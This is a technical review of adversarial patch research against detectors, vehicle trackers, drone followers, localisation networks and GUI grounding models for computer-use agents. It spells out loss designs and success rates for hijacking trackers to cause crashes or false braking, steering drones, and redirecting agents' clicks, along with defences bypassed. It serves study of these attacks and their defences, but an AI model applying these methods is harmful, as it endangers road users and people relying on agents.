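A pedestrian patch from April 2026 comes with a stronger argument for combining losses. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that an attack on a single output fails because the rest of the detector compensates. If only the confidence falls, they say, accurate box coordinates let post-processing recover the detection. If only the boxes move, the scores stay high and the detector still reports the person. Their patch, TriPatch, minimises a weighted sum of three attack terms:

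```
confidence term = mean over n of     c_n
box term        = mean over n, m of  IoU(B_n, B*_m) × c_n
NMS term        = mean over i, j of  φ(IoU(B_i, B_j) − T) × c_i × c_j
```

Here c_n is the confidence score of candidate n, B_n is its box, B*_m is a true pedestrian box, and i and j index pairs of high-scoring candidates. T is the NMS threshold, typically 0.5, and φ(u) = log(1 + e^u) is a smooth penalty. A fourth term keeps the patch's colours printable.

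The second half of the argument is correct, as Cao and colleagues' failed attempt to hide a person with an IoU loss alone showed.

No step in the standard detection pipeline raises a candidate's score because its coordinates are good, so accurate boxes can't bring back candidates that have fallen below the cutoff. A detection can survive a score attack when the patch misses some of the candidates, but only because their scores stay above the cutoff. Cao and colleagues observed the same asymmetry between scores and coordinates, since optimising only the confidence score succeeded to some extent.

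Yan and colleagues' own comparison shows how effective patches can be when their loss uses only scores, as in AdvPatch and T-SEA. They trained and tested patches on the same detector, using INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, and defined mAP without a patch as 100%.

| Detector | AdvPatch | T-SEA | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 13.89 | 14.17 | 11.98 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67 | 23.08 | 18.87 |
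| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 8.76 | 6.19 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78 | 11.89 | 6.95 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 31.16 | 28.40 |

TriPatch reduced mAP the most on all eight detectors in the full comparison. But score-only patches also removed most of the detectors' accuracy, and the methods differ in more than their loss functions.

Using YOLOv5 and INRIA, Yan and colleagues removed one term at a time and report that the attack became weaker each time, including when they removed the box term. This shows that the box term is useful, but not that it helps by moving boxes, because it also contains the confidence score. For a candidate with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8, the term equals 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and halving either the score or the IoU lowers it to 0.36. A cleaner test would hold the scores in the box term fixed, so that its gradient could act only on the coordinates.

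The NMS term has the same ambiguity, and it is doubtful that it serves its stated purpose. Yan and colleagues want high-scoring boxes to suppress one another, but φ grows with the overlap, so minimising it moves boxes apart and NMS deletes fewer of them. With T at 0.5, going from complete overlap to none lowers φ only from 0.97 to 0.47. Lowering the scores can bring the whole term close to zero, so much of the term's benefit probably comes from lower scores.

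The physical tests don't settle the matter either. Volunteers 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera wore a printed patch, 24 cm square, meant to make the detector miss them. Yan and colleagues measured mAP and attack success, but not how far any remaining box had moved.

### Holding the class while the box moves

Nearly all of this evidence concerns attacks for which any error counts as success. Since mAP penalises both wrong labels and badly displaced boxes, an attack with a combined loss can lower mAP even if one of the loss terms has no effect. A location attack, by contrast, fails if the detection's confidence score collapses.

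Zhu and colleagues avoided the conflict by having LDAP minimise either its classification loss or its location loss, depending on the task. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that an attack on one task harms that task more than a joint attack on several does, which supports this choice when only the amount of damage matters. But LDAP's location loss has no term that preserves the predicted class, which may be why some of its boxes vanished.

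*Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) addresses a problem closer to the location attacker's, in networks that perform several tasks at once. The attack maximises the loss on one task while keeping performance on the others at or above its normal level. One way to enforce this is to give each protected task a weight in the loss and raise the weight after any trial in which that task got worse. If the weight is too large, the protected task improves beyond its normal level and the attack on the target weakens. Raising the car's score from 0.92 to 0.97, for example, doesn't help the attacker and could reduce the box's displacement.

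Changing the weights during the optimisation might waste less. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks on image classifiers, with goals such as fooling several of them with one image. It starts from a standard method that recalculates the weights at every step to find a direction that improves all the objectives. With the lopsided gradients (1, 0) and (−8, 6), that method would give displacement a weight of 0.92, and the step would move the box 0.55 units to the right while raising the score slightly.

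Bui and colleagues found that this method could still get stuck on one dominant task and waste effort on goals it had already met. Their version shifts weight towards goals not yet met. A location attack could use the same rule, working on displacement while the car's score is safely above the cutoff and returning to the score when it drops too low. Fixed weights don't allow that switch, and Ma and colleagues found that a plain weighted sum was not enough for ControlLoc.

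## Moving a tracked vehicle

A self-driving car's software links each object's boxes across frames into a tracker, a record of the object's position and velocity, and uses the trackers to plan the car's path. Because of this step, called multi-object tracking, one box in one frame doesn't usually make the car brake, and many of the detector's mistakes have little effect. If the detector misses a car for a few frames, the car's tracker continues. A box that jumps sideways does more harm, because the software infers a velocity from the jump.

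### How boxes become velocities

For each tracker, a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements) predicts the object's next box by adding the estimated velocity to the last position. The software then pairs predicted boxes with detected ones, most often by IoU, and rejects pairs that overlap too little. Each matched box corrects its tracker's position and velocity. A higher setting for detection noise makes this correction smaller because the filter gives more weight to its own prediction.

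To keep detection errors from creating or destroying trackers, the software starts a tracker only after detecting an object in H consecutive frames, and drops one only after R frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

With R at 60, an attack that hides a car must succeed for 60 frames in a row to remove it from the trackers, because a single matched detection resets the count. Jia and colleagues express this as a required success rate of over 98%, from 59/60. If failures were independent, an attack that works in 98.3% of frames would still succeed in 60 consecutive frames only about 36% of the time. But a patch that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, and long runs do occur, as with Cao and colleagues' printed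 patch.

### A hijacked tracker, frame by frame

In this example, the car from the earlier examples has a 100-pixel-wide box centred at pixel 208 and isn't moving across the image. The tracking software accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each matched box shifts the tracker's position estimate by 40% of the gap between prediction and detection, and changes its velocity estimate by 20% of that gap per frame. A patch moves the car's box 50 pixels to the right in frame 1, then hides the car from the detector in frames 2 to 4.

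| Frame | Detected centre | Predicted centre | Tracker's centre afterwards | Velocity (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 208 | 208 | 208 | 0 |
| 1 | 258 | 208 | 228 | 10 |
| 2 | none | 238 | 238 | 10 |
| 3 | none | 248 | 248 | 10 |
| 4 | none | 258 | 258 | 10 |
| 5 | 208 | 268 | 268 | 10 |

In frame 1, the displaced box has an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33, with the predicted box, so the tracker matches it to the same car and estimates that the car is moving right. In frame 5, the attack is over and the detector again puts the car's box in the correct position. But the tracker's predicted box is now 60 pixels away, so the IoU is 40/160, or 0.25, and the match fails.

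The old tracker then keeps drifting to the right until frame 61, when it has gone 60 frames without a match. Meanwhile, the real car needs six detections before it gets a new tracker, in frame 10. For a third of a second, no tracker follows the car correctly, and for about two seconds the software plans around a car that isn't there.

The attack needed both displacement and hiding to work in this time. The displaced box gives the tracker a false velocity, and hiding the car gives the tracker time to drift away at that velocity. If the patch had only hidden the car in frames 1 to 4, the tracker would have stayed at 208 with a velocity of zero and matched the car again in frame 5. If the attack had stopped after displacing the box in frame 1, the prediction for frame 2 would have been 238, with an IoU of 0.54 with the real box, and the software would have corrected the tracker.

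The matching threshold also limits the displacement, here to 53.8 pixels sideways. If the box moves farther, the tracker ignores it. The original box must also disappear, since it would otherwise be the better match.

Jia and colleagues, who call this technique tracker hijacking, describe two uses. In a "move-in" attack, the tracker for a parked car drifts into the road, and the approaching self-driving car brakes unnecessarily. In a "move-out" attack, the tracker for the car ahead drifts off the road, and the self-driving car may hit that car. The move-out attack has less time to work. At 40 km/h, a car covers only 2.2 metres in the fifth of a second that H adds.

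### The first test of tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues chose 20 clips from 100 randomly sampled dashboard videos in the Berkeley Deep Drive collection, ten for each use. The detector was YOLOv3. For each attacked frame, their method looks for the displacement that produces the weakest match the tracking software will still accept, then optimises a patch on the back of the car with a weighted sum:

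```
loss = erasing term + λ × fabrication term
```

The erasing term lowers the scores of candidates around the target position. The fabrication term penalises errors in a new box's centre, size, score and class. This second term is needed only for the frame that gives the tracker its false velocity. After that, its weight λ can be 0, because the patch only has to hide the car.

On average, fooling the detector in 2 to 3 consecutive frames was enough to hijack the tracker. One frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. With three frames, the attack succeeded almost every time, compared with at most about 25% for a patch that only hid the target car. The hiding patch succeeded because the camera car sometimes turned while the target was hidden, and the target could then reappear too far from its tracker to be matched.

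Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames. A parked car moves outwards in the image as the camera car approaches, so a push towards the road contrasts more sharply with that motion and makes the car harder to match afterwards.

These figures count frames in which the detector has already been fooled, so they don't show how often a patch can fool it. Ma and colleagues, who later built ControlLoc, point out that the evaluation used manually specified box positions instead of a detector's output. The near-100% result therefore shows how vulnerable the tracking software is to an attacker who controls the box. When Ma and colleagues optimised actual patches with the 2019 method, the average success rate was 20.69%, even without printing or displaying the patches.

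Lowering R makes the false tracker disappear sooner, but it doesn't prevent hijacking. With R at 5 and H at 2, hijacking still succeeded almost every time after three attacked frames. A lower R also makes ordinary hiding attacks easier, because with R at 5 they need only five consecutive frames to remove a car's tracker.

### Trackers that follow a single object

Some trackers follow one object that a person has marked at the start. They use the marked region as a template and look for it in each new frame, usually with a neural network. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) introduced AttrackZone, an attack on this kind of tracker. It uses a projector to cast a pattern into the scene and take control of the tracked box. In digital and physical tests, it achieved its goals 92% of the time and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average.

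An attacker can compute gradients through such a tracker, but not through the matching and the H and R rules in multi-object tracking. Ma and colleagues give this as one reason AttrackZone doesn't carry over to self-driving software. They also note that AttrackZone works by swapping the labels "target" and "background", which a multi-object system doesn't assign in that way.

Their other two reasons seem more fundamental. A single-object tracker takes the highest-scoring box, so the attacker's box only has to score highest and can lie far from the previous one. In multi-object tracking, the new box has to overlap the old position, and the original box has to fall below the confidence cutoff. The missing gradients are less of an obstacle, because ControlLoc doesn't use gradients from the tracking software either. It works out in advance where the box should go and attacks only the detector.

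Altering a single-object tracker's predicted box can also do more harm than making the tracker lose its target. *FlyTrap* (2025) studies drones that follow a target by keeping its box centred and at its original size. If an attack makes the drone lose its target, an operator can recover by selecting the target again. A box that is too small makes the drone fly closer, and FlyTrap uses this to bring the drone within reach of a net gun or crash it into the target.

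### How ControlLoc builds the false box

*WIP* (2023), a work-in-progress paper by Ma and three colleagues, outlined an attack that controls the detected box to mislead multi-object tracking. ControlLoc followed as a preprint in June 2024, and a revised version appeared at a computer security conference in October 2025. The attacker needs the detector's weights and the IoU threshold for matching, but not the rest of the tracking software.

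To choose the target box, ControlLoc slides a copy of the car's original box in the desired direction until its IoU with the original drops to the matching threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the 100-pixel box can move 53 whole pixels. The procedure as printed returns 54 pixels, the first position below the threshold, which looks like a mistake. The 2019 method searched for the best position against a particular tracking algorithm, whereas ControlLoc needs only the threshold, which Ma and colleagues say is generally similar across systems.

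A filter then picks the candidates to work on. The target box is centred at pixel 261, which falls in the cell from 256 to 288 on YOLOv3's coarsest grid. From that cell, ControlLoc selects the anchor that overlaps the target most. Using the target's own cell gets around YOLOv3's limit on where a cell can place a box's centre. The original box comes from the cell between 192 and 224, and its candidates are the ones to erase. For YOLOX, which has no anchors, the filter searches slightly farther in the attack direction.

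Two losses act on these candidates:

```
score loss      = mean over boxes to erase of   [score > cutoff] × score²
                + μ × mean over new boxes of    (1 − score)²

regression loss = mean over new boxes of        −log IoU(box, target)
                + β × mean over new boxes of    (distance between centres)²
```

The bracket equals 1 if the score is above the cutoff and 0 otherwise, so a candidate stops contributing once the detector would discard it. Unlike LDAP's location loss, the regression loss specifies a whole box, including its size.

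Neither loss contains a term for the class "car". The score is the probability that an object is present multiplied by the highest class score, whichever class that is. The new box is probably still labeled "car" in most cases because it covers about half of a car.

Ma and colleagues don't add the two losses. At each step, they run NMS and check which boxes are left:

```
if the new box remains and every box to erase is gone:  minimise the regression loss
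otherwise:                                              minimise the score loss
```

Suppose the candidate in the target cell starts with a score of 0.02. The score loss raises it above the cutoff and lowers the original box's score. Once only the new box remains after NMS, the optimization switches to the regression loss, which moves the box towards pixel 261. If that lowers the new box's score too far or lets the original box return, the next step uses the score loss again. The switching rule depends only on whether each box survives NMS, so it doesn't need a gradient from NMS.

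Like Bui and colleagues' method, the rule avoids wasting effort on goals already met.

### Switching losses or adding them

For comparison, Ma and colleagues minimised the regression loss plus η times the score loss, with η set to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the three lower values, the new box's score barely rose. At 1,000 the score rose, but the box no longer moved properly to the target. With the switching rule, all the losses fell.

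They attribute the failure to the new box's low initial score, which produces a weak gradient. The formula supports this. If the score comes from a single sigmoid, the gradient of (1 − score)² with respect to the sigmoid's input is proportional to score × (1 − score)². At a score of 0.02, this gradient is about one eighth of its peak, which occurs at a score of one third, so a strong regression gradient can easily dominate it.

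Switching clearly beats a fixed weighted sum in this comparison, which shows losses during optimisation rather than success rates. Other methods may beat it too. Ma and colleagues did not try rescaling the two gradients to equal length before adding them, which would also address the imbalance.

Patch placement mattered at least as much. Before optimising the final patch, ControlLoc chooses its position by optimising a perturbation together with a mask that sets the perturbation's strength at each pixel. The optimisation pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1 and towards a single patch-sized rectangle on the rear of the car, which marks where a patch would have the most influence. Move-in attacks succeeded 90% of the time and move-out attacks 80% with the patch in the chosen position, compared with 20% for each type when the patch was placed randomly on the rear.

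In the preprint, Ma and colleagues note that the method tends to place the patch on the side of the car opposite to the direction the box is meant to move, so a patch meant to move the box to the right usually sits on the left of the car. This may be because the patch has to suppress the evidence for the car's left edge, but they don't test this explanation.

### Results on recorded driving

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOX and the one in Apollo) with four tracking algorithms. They used 20 clips from each of two driving datasets, Berkeley Deep Drive and KITTI. They inserted the patches digitally, and each covered 12% of the target vehicle on average. An attack counted as successful if the vehicle's detected box no longer matched any existing tracker when the attack ended.

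| Detector | Move-in (%) | Move-out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's detector | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 100 | 100 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 | 100 |
| YOLOX | 98.8 | 91.3 |

The average attack success rate was 98.1%, and successful attacks took 2.8 frames on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLOX resisted the attacks better because it has no anchors, but it was the only detector they describe as anchor-free. They also rank the tracking algorithms by robustness, but the most and least robust differ by 4 clips out of 160, which is too small a difference to support much of a ranking.

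The success criterion measures whether the software lost the car's tracker, but not how far or how fast the false tracker moved, which determines whether the self-driving car brakes or swerves.

In tests with Apollo's tracking software and the Berkeley clips, ControlLoc succeeded in 99.4% of cases on three detectors and 90% on YOLOX, compared with 24.8% and 8.3% for the 2019 method. The 2019 method made the car's box disappear when λ was low, and left the box unchanged or produced several boxes when λ was high.

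Better patch placement alone could explain much of the fourfold difference, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new losses. Ma and colleagues list random placement among the older method's weaknesses, and ControlLoc itself fell to 20% with random placement.

### Trials with a real car

For the physical trials, Ma and colleagues mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. The monitor played an advertisement with four altered frames. As in the worked example, one displaced the car's box and three hid the car from the detector. The researchers ran Apollo's detector and tracking software on the footage.

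They varied the sideways distance between the two vehicles (four positions about a metre apart), the light (sunny, cloudy and night) and the background (six places). That makes 72 conditions, with five videos each. ControlLoc succeeded in 79% of the videos and the 2019 method in none. The older method used the same kind of display and the same simulated variations during optimisation, so its failure also serves as a rough control, showing that a monitor displaying an adversarial pattern wasn't enough by itself to hijack the tracker.

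The success rate was 87% in cloudy weather, 77% in sunshine, which made the display look dimmer, and 73% at night, when the display caused glare. The rate varied more with position, averaging 87% at the two positions used for move-in attacks and 70.5% at the two used for move-out attacks. At the smallest sideways distance, where a collision with the car ahead would be most likely, it averaged only 61%.

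ControlLoc has an advantage in such trials over patches that hide objects, because it has to work for only a few frames and can be optimised for a narrow range of distances. A patch that hides an object has to keep working as the camera approaches.

It's less clear whether a printed patch could do the same. In the preprint, Ma and colleagues reported a 77.5% success rate with printed patches about 74 centimetres square, over eight conditions with five videos each. The published version uses the monitor instead and describes static patches, including printed ones, as insufficient because the attack has to displace the box and then hide the car. That reasoning fits the worked example but is hard to reconcile with the preprint's result. A printed patch's effect can change as the camera moves, so it might displace the box in one frame and suppress it in the next, though an attacker would have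 little control over the order.

### From a false tracker to a crash

To find out how a self-driving car would respond, Ma and colleagues used Apollo with the LGSVL driving simulator. They took the speed, duration and position of the hijacked trackers from the physical trials and fed false trackers with those properties into Apollo, instead of putting the patch in the simulated scene. The simulation therefore tests the planning software's response to a successful hijacking.

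The published paper gives conflicting results:

| Part of the paper | Unnecessary stops (move-in) | Collisions (move-out) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 96.3% | 72.5% | not given |
| Introduction and conclusion | not given | not given | 84.4% |
| Results section | 82.9% | 72.1% | 77.5% |

The 84.4% is the mean of the two figures in the abstract, so there are two sets of results. Success means a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in both, so different definitions don't explain the gap. The collision rates are nearly equal, and almost all of the difference comes from the stops.

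The abstract may contain results from an earlier, smaller test. The results section describes ten runs per scenario, with speeds from 10 to 70 km/h. If the speeds rose in steps of 10, two positions give 140 runs for each type of attack, and 82.9% and 72.1% correspond to 116 and 101 of them. No whole number of runs out of 140 gives 72.5% or 96.3%, but 58 and 77 out of 80 do, and the preprint used 80 runs for each type. However, the preprint's average was different again, at 81.3%. The 77.5% in the results section is the safest figure to use.

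Move-out attacks could fail at low speed because the effect could wear off before the self-driving car reached the car ahead. Move-in attacks could fail at high speed because the self-driving car could pass the parked car before the false tracker had moved far enough to make it brake.

### Which defences ControlLoc got past

Several defences look for objects that behave implausibly, but they did little against ControlLoc. PercepGuard checks whether an object moves as its class should. Ma and colleagues got past it in 98.8% of cases, because the false tracker belongs to a car and moves like one. PhySense also checks an object's appearance and its interactions with other objects, and the attack got past it in 89.16% of cases. A third system, VOGUES, raised false alarms in 95% of ordinary multi-object scenes, so it wasn't usable here.

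They also tried filtering the image before detection, using JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, added noise and two kinds of smoothing. Only median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, helped noticeably. Strong blur stopped some attacks but lowered the detector's mAP on ordinary images.

Adding a second sensor helped more, as long as the software gave that sensor priority. Apollo can combine camera detections with those from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. With the camera as the main sensor, the attack still succeeded 76.8% of the time. With LiDAR as the main sensor, the software could often correct the error, though Ma and colleagues give no rate for this.

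They suggest managing unmatched trackers more strictly, for instance by considering how confident the software is in each one. This could help in the worked example, where the false tracker survives from frame 5 onwards with no detection to support it, while the detector reports a car 60 pixels away. But a real car that passes behind a lorry also leaves its tracker unmatched, so stricter rules would lose some real vehicles.

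The weakness is common in this kind of tracking software. Ma and colleagues surveyed 15 leading algorithms with public code on the MOT17 tracking benchmark and found that 87% used the same H and R design. But they didn't attack a commercial self-driving system or a two-stage detector, or test a patch made on one detector against another. Trackers that don't rely on separate detections may have different weaknesses. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks one such type, which carries learned descriptions of objects from frame to frame.

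### New evidence from 2026

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to these results, although neither repeats the ControlLoc experiments. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) added faint noise to whole images from a driving simulator, using a loss that raises detection scores and shrinks boxes. They ran YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four tracking algorithms and concluded that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise tracking, which seems to contradict the title of Jia and colleagues' paper.

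With YOLOv3, HOTA, a combined score for detection and tracking, fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. MOTA, which is 1 minus the ratio of errors to true objects, fell as low as −772.6%, or nearly nine errors for every true object.

The two findings are compatible. Jia and colleagues showed that hiding a car for a few frames rarely affects its tracker. Wu and colleagues attacked 300 consecutive frames and flooded the tracking software with false boxes, which can last long enough to satisfy H. Tracking was largely unaffected in the first few frames, when false boxes were rare. When they used one noise pattern for all frames, the detector labelled most of the false boxes as birds or chairs, which vehicle-tracking software would often filter out. Such an attack makes tracking unreliable, but it doesn't steer a particular car's tracker into a chosen lane.

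The other study is closer to ControlLoc and challenges its claim that the pattern must change over time. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, optimised a fixed camouflage for a car's bodywork. It is designed so that, as a self-driving car passes and its viewing angle changes, the predicted box for the camouflaged car shifts a little farther in each of three frames. The boxes are three-dimensional, with positions in metres.

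The loss used by Ju and colleagues rewards displacement in the chosen direction and uniform steps from frame to frame. Another term keeps the box's confidence, size and orientation close to their original values. When they removed this term, the displacement barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.64 metres, but a measure of how closely the box matched the original fell from 0.82 to 0.60. The simulated car also braked hard less often. This is direct evidence that an attack can preserve most of a detection while moving its box, with little effect on displacement.

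On scenes not used to make the camouflage, the average displacement in the third frame was between 0.39 and 0.70 metres, depending on the detector and type of car. The simulated self-driving car braked hard in 48% to 67% of cases. The highest reported rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenes with vans, and Ju and colleagues had optimised the camouflage on those same scenes.

Displacement may not explain all of the braking. Without the term that rewards displacement, the box moved only 0.12 metres on average, yet the simulated car still braked hard in 16% or 23% of cases, depending on the planning software. A braking rate for the same scenes without camouflage would show how much of the braking the attack caused.

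The camouflage also depended heavily on the detector. When Ju and colleagues tested it on a detector they hadn't used to make it, the displacement in the third frame was at most 0.13 metres. They used only recorded scenes and simulation, so it is unknown whether a painted car could cause the same drift on a real road.

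## Patches against models that output a position directly

Some neural networks take an image and return coordinates without generating candidate boxes, so they have no score cutoff and no NMS. Attacking them helps test why a detector's boxes are hard to move. If the main obstacle is how the detector chooses between candidates, a patch should be able to shift these networks' coordinates fairly easily.

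### Minimising the distance to a chosen position

With white-box access, the attacker can use the distance between the predicted position and a chosen one as the loss:

```
loss = ‖ f(A(x, P, T)) − p* ‖
```

Here A pastes patch P into image x with the placement and size set by T, f is the network, and p* is the chosen position. By the chain rule, the gradient has three factors:

```
gradient for P = u × (change of f per image pixel)
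                   × (change of image per patch pixel)
```

The unit vector u points from the chosen position to the predicted one. Suppose the network places a person at (1.5, 0.2), in metres ahead and to the side, and the attacker wants (1, −1). The errors are 0.5 and 1.2 metres, the distance is 1.3 metres, and u is (0.38, 0.92), so the next step mostly targets the sideways coordinate.

This u has the same length whether the prediction is 10 centimetres or 10 metres from the target, while an IoU loss has no gradient once the two boxes no longer overlap. The network's output is also the final prediction, so whenever the loss falls, the prediction has moved closer to the target.

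### Steering one drone with another

*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) applied this loss to PULP-Frontnet, a network for very small drones. PULP-Frontnet takes a 160 × 96 pixel image and estimates a person's position in metres relative to the drone and the direction the person is facing. The drone uses the estimate to follow the person. In the proposed attack, a second drone carries a patch into the view of the first drone's camera.

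The attack had two target positions, both 1 metre ahead, with one 1 metre to the left and the other 1 metre to the right. The same patch had to work for both, but it could appear in a different place and at a different size for each. The attacking drone would choose between the targets by moving. Hanfeld and colleagues therefore optimised the placements as well as the patch, and compared four methods:

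- Fixed optimisation changes only the patch and keeps random placements.
- Joint optimisation updates the patch and placements together by gradient descent.
- Split optimisation alternates between the patch and the placements, and also tries random new placements.
- Hybrid optimisation updates both together, then refines the placements with random restarts.

Fixed optimisation did worst. On held-out images, the hybrid method's loss was 42% lower than the joint method's and 4% lower than the split method's, but the hybrid method took about 30 times as long as joint optimisation. Gradient descent can therefore end at a poor placement even when the network has no candidates to select from.

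With the best method for each starting image, the average loss was between 0.024 and 0.052 for patches that started as a face, and 0.099 for one that started as a white square. The loss formula adds up distances in metres over the targets, so these figures correspond to average errors of less than 10 centimetres. Hanfeld and colleagues inserted the patches digitally into images from the same collection they had used for optimisation.

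The attack worked well with up to four target positions, but adding positions that were rare in PULP-Frontnet's training data, such as a person far above or below the drone, increased the loss. Targets on one side were also harder to reach, because most of the people in the images stood on the other. This difficulty comes from predicting coordinates rather than selecting candidates.

### From one patch to real flights

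In the sequel, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), the attacking drone carries several patches and turns to show one of them. The attacker therefore also has to make a discrete choice of which patch to use for each target. Hanfeld and colleagues smooth this choice during optimisation by weighting each patch's loss in proportion to e^(−loss). If two patches have losses of 0.1 and 1.5 for a target, they get weights of 80% and 20%. Using three patches instead of one clearly lowered the loss, while going from three to five helped much less.

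The real drone runs a quantised version of PULP-Frontnet, which stores the weights as low-precision integers. With joint optimisation, a patch made on the full-precision network had a loss of 0.052 on the quantised one, compared with 0.046 for a patch made on the quantised network. With split optimisation, the loss was four times as large for the patch made on the full-precision network, at 0.192 compared with 0.048.

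For the flight tests, Hanfeld and colleagues made two patches for five target positions. They wanted the victim drone to follow a smooth path that extended 0.5 metres to either side of a midpoint, and they measured its average distance from its intended position on that path.

| In the flight space | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Victim and person | 0.57 |
| Victim and attacker | 0.47 |
| Victim, attacker and person | 0.34 |

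These errors are large for such a short path. A drone hovering at the midpoint would never have been more than 0.5 metres off. The lowest error is also misleading, because in the second half of that flight the person drew the victim away from the attacker and happened to lead it closer to the desired path. Hanfeld and colleagues blame the high errors on drag from the patch, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast, but they didn't fly a plain sheet of the same size as a control. The flights suggest that the patch could distract the victim from the person, but they are weak evidence that the attacker could steer it precisely.

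### A billboard that shifts a car's estimate of its own position

Brand, Naeh and Teitelman (2022), in *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks*, attacked a network that estimates a car's own position and heading from a single camera image. This task is self-localisation rather than object detection, but it is a useful comparison because the network outputs coordinates directly.

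The car drove in a simulated city district of about 1.4 by 1.1 kilometres. The patch, a grid of 16 × 16 coloured squares, covered a billboard just before an intersection where the car was supposed to turn right. Brand and colleagues wanted the network to place the car farther back along the street than it was, so that the car would prepare for the turn too late.

Although they had trained the network themselves, they didn't use its gradients. To pass a gradient back to the billboard, they would have needed a differentiable version of the software that draws the city, which their hardware couldn't handle at that scale. They used random search instead, changing a small part of the patch and keeping the change if it improved this score:

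```
score = [ n_B × Σ |d|^α  −  n_F × Σ |d|^α ] / (n_B + n_F)²
           (backward)        (forward)
```

Here n_B and n_F are the numbers of images in which the patch moves the estimate backward and forward, d is the distance between the predicted and true positions, and α is a power between 0 and 1. With an ordinary squared loss, the search had produced a patch that worked much better on a few images but had little effect on the rest. A power below 1 discourages this. If α is 0.5, one error of 100 metres adds 10 to the backward sum, while four errors of 25 metres add 20.

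The car's navigation software smooths the predictions by fitting a line through the latest eight. Starting about 60 metres before the intersection, the patch shifted the smoothed estimate backward by up to 33 metres compared with a plain black billboard. The estimate entered the zone where the car prepares to turn only when the car was already leaving that zone, so the car would have driven straight on. With black, white and random billboards, the software detected the zone in time.

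The largest shift was only slightly more than the network's average error of 30.4 metres on ordinary test images. However, smoothing can't cancel errors that all point backward, though it can partly cancel errors that point in different directions. Brand and colleagues tested the attack on 40 images from one simulated street, so it's unclear how well it would work elsewhere.

### Coordinates written as digits

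Vision-language models take an image and a written request, and reply in text. Some can locate an object by writing its coordinates as digits. *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced three attacks on the boxes these models predict for described objects. The first makes the boxes wrong without aiming for a particular position, the second gives every object the same box, chosen by the attacker, and the third swaps the boxes of objects within an image.

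Later work has studied grounding models, which take a screenshot and an instruction and output where to click. Software agents use these models to operate a computer. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025), Zhao, Chen and Wang added faint noise to screenshots to make the click land in the top-left corner, within a region covering 0.04% of the image. At high resolution, this worked in 9.85% of cases on UGround, which outputs a point, and 0.43% on OS-Atlas, which outputs a box whose centre becomes the click. At low resolution, it worked in 23.30% of cases on UGround, 3.66% on OS-Atlas and 76.33% on a third model, SeeClick.

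Zhao and colleagues suggest that boxes may be harder to target than points. An attacker must control four numbers for a box and two for a point, but OS-Atlas and UGround also differ in other ways.

The most informative results are from *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, August 2026), which attacked the same two models by adding noise of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255 across the whole screenshot. The attack used full access to the models and 100 gradient steps.

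Both models express coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000 and output one digit at a time, choosing the most probable. This choice blocks the gradient, as NMS does. To get a gradient, Ran and Zhao first averaged the possible digits, weighted by probability, and built a "soft" coordinate from the averages.

The average can match the target while the output is far away. In their example, the target's hundreds digit is 5, and the model gives probabilities of 0.48 to the digit 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The average is exactly 5, but the model outputs 1. For targeted attacks, they therefore raised the probability of each target digit directly:

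```
loss = − Σ_j a_j × log p_j(target digit) / Σ_j a_j
```

The weight a_j is 100 for the hundreds digit, 10 for the tens digit and 1 for the ones digit, so a wrong hundreds digit counts more than a wrong ones digit.

The table compares four losses. "Target" is the percentage of clicks that landed on an incorrect screen element chosen at random in advance, and "miss" is the percentage that landed anywhere outside the correct element.

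| Loss based on | OS-Atlas, target | UGround, target | OS-Atlas, miss | UGround, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 13.13 | 15.61 | 37.91 | 27.07 |
| Distance of the soft click | 15.73 | 27.59 | 75.07 | 72.93 |
| Digit probabilities, equal weights | 35.24 | 50.69 | 43.88 | 26.98 |
| Digit probabilities, place weights | 44.86 | 62.67 | 62.65 | 53.87 |

The distance loss was the best at causing misses but poor at hitting a target. When it failed to hit the target on OS-Atlas, the soft click was typically only 0.028 from the target, but the click the model actually output was typically 0.396 away. These distances are measured with each side of the screen scaled to length 1.

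During optimisation, Ran and Zhao fed the model the target answer up to each digit and measured the probabilities for the next one. Under these conditions, the place-weighted attack made the target's hundreds digit the most probable in 96% of cases on OS-Atlas. When the model generated its own answer, the hundreds digit matched the target's in only 58% of cases. Each token the model outputs affects the probabilities of those that follow, so an early token that differs from the target answer can make later ones differ too.

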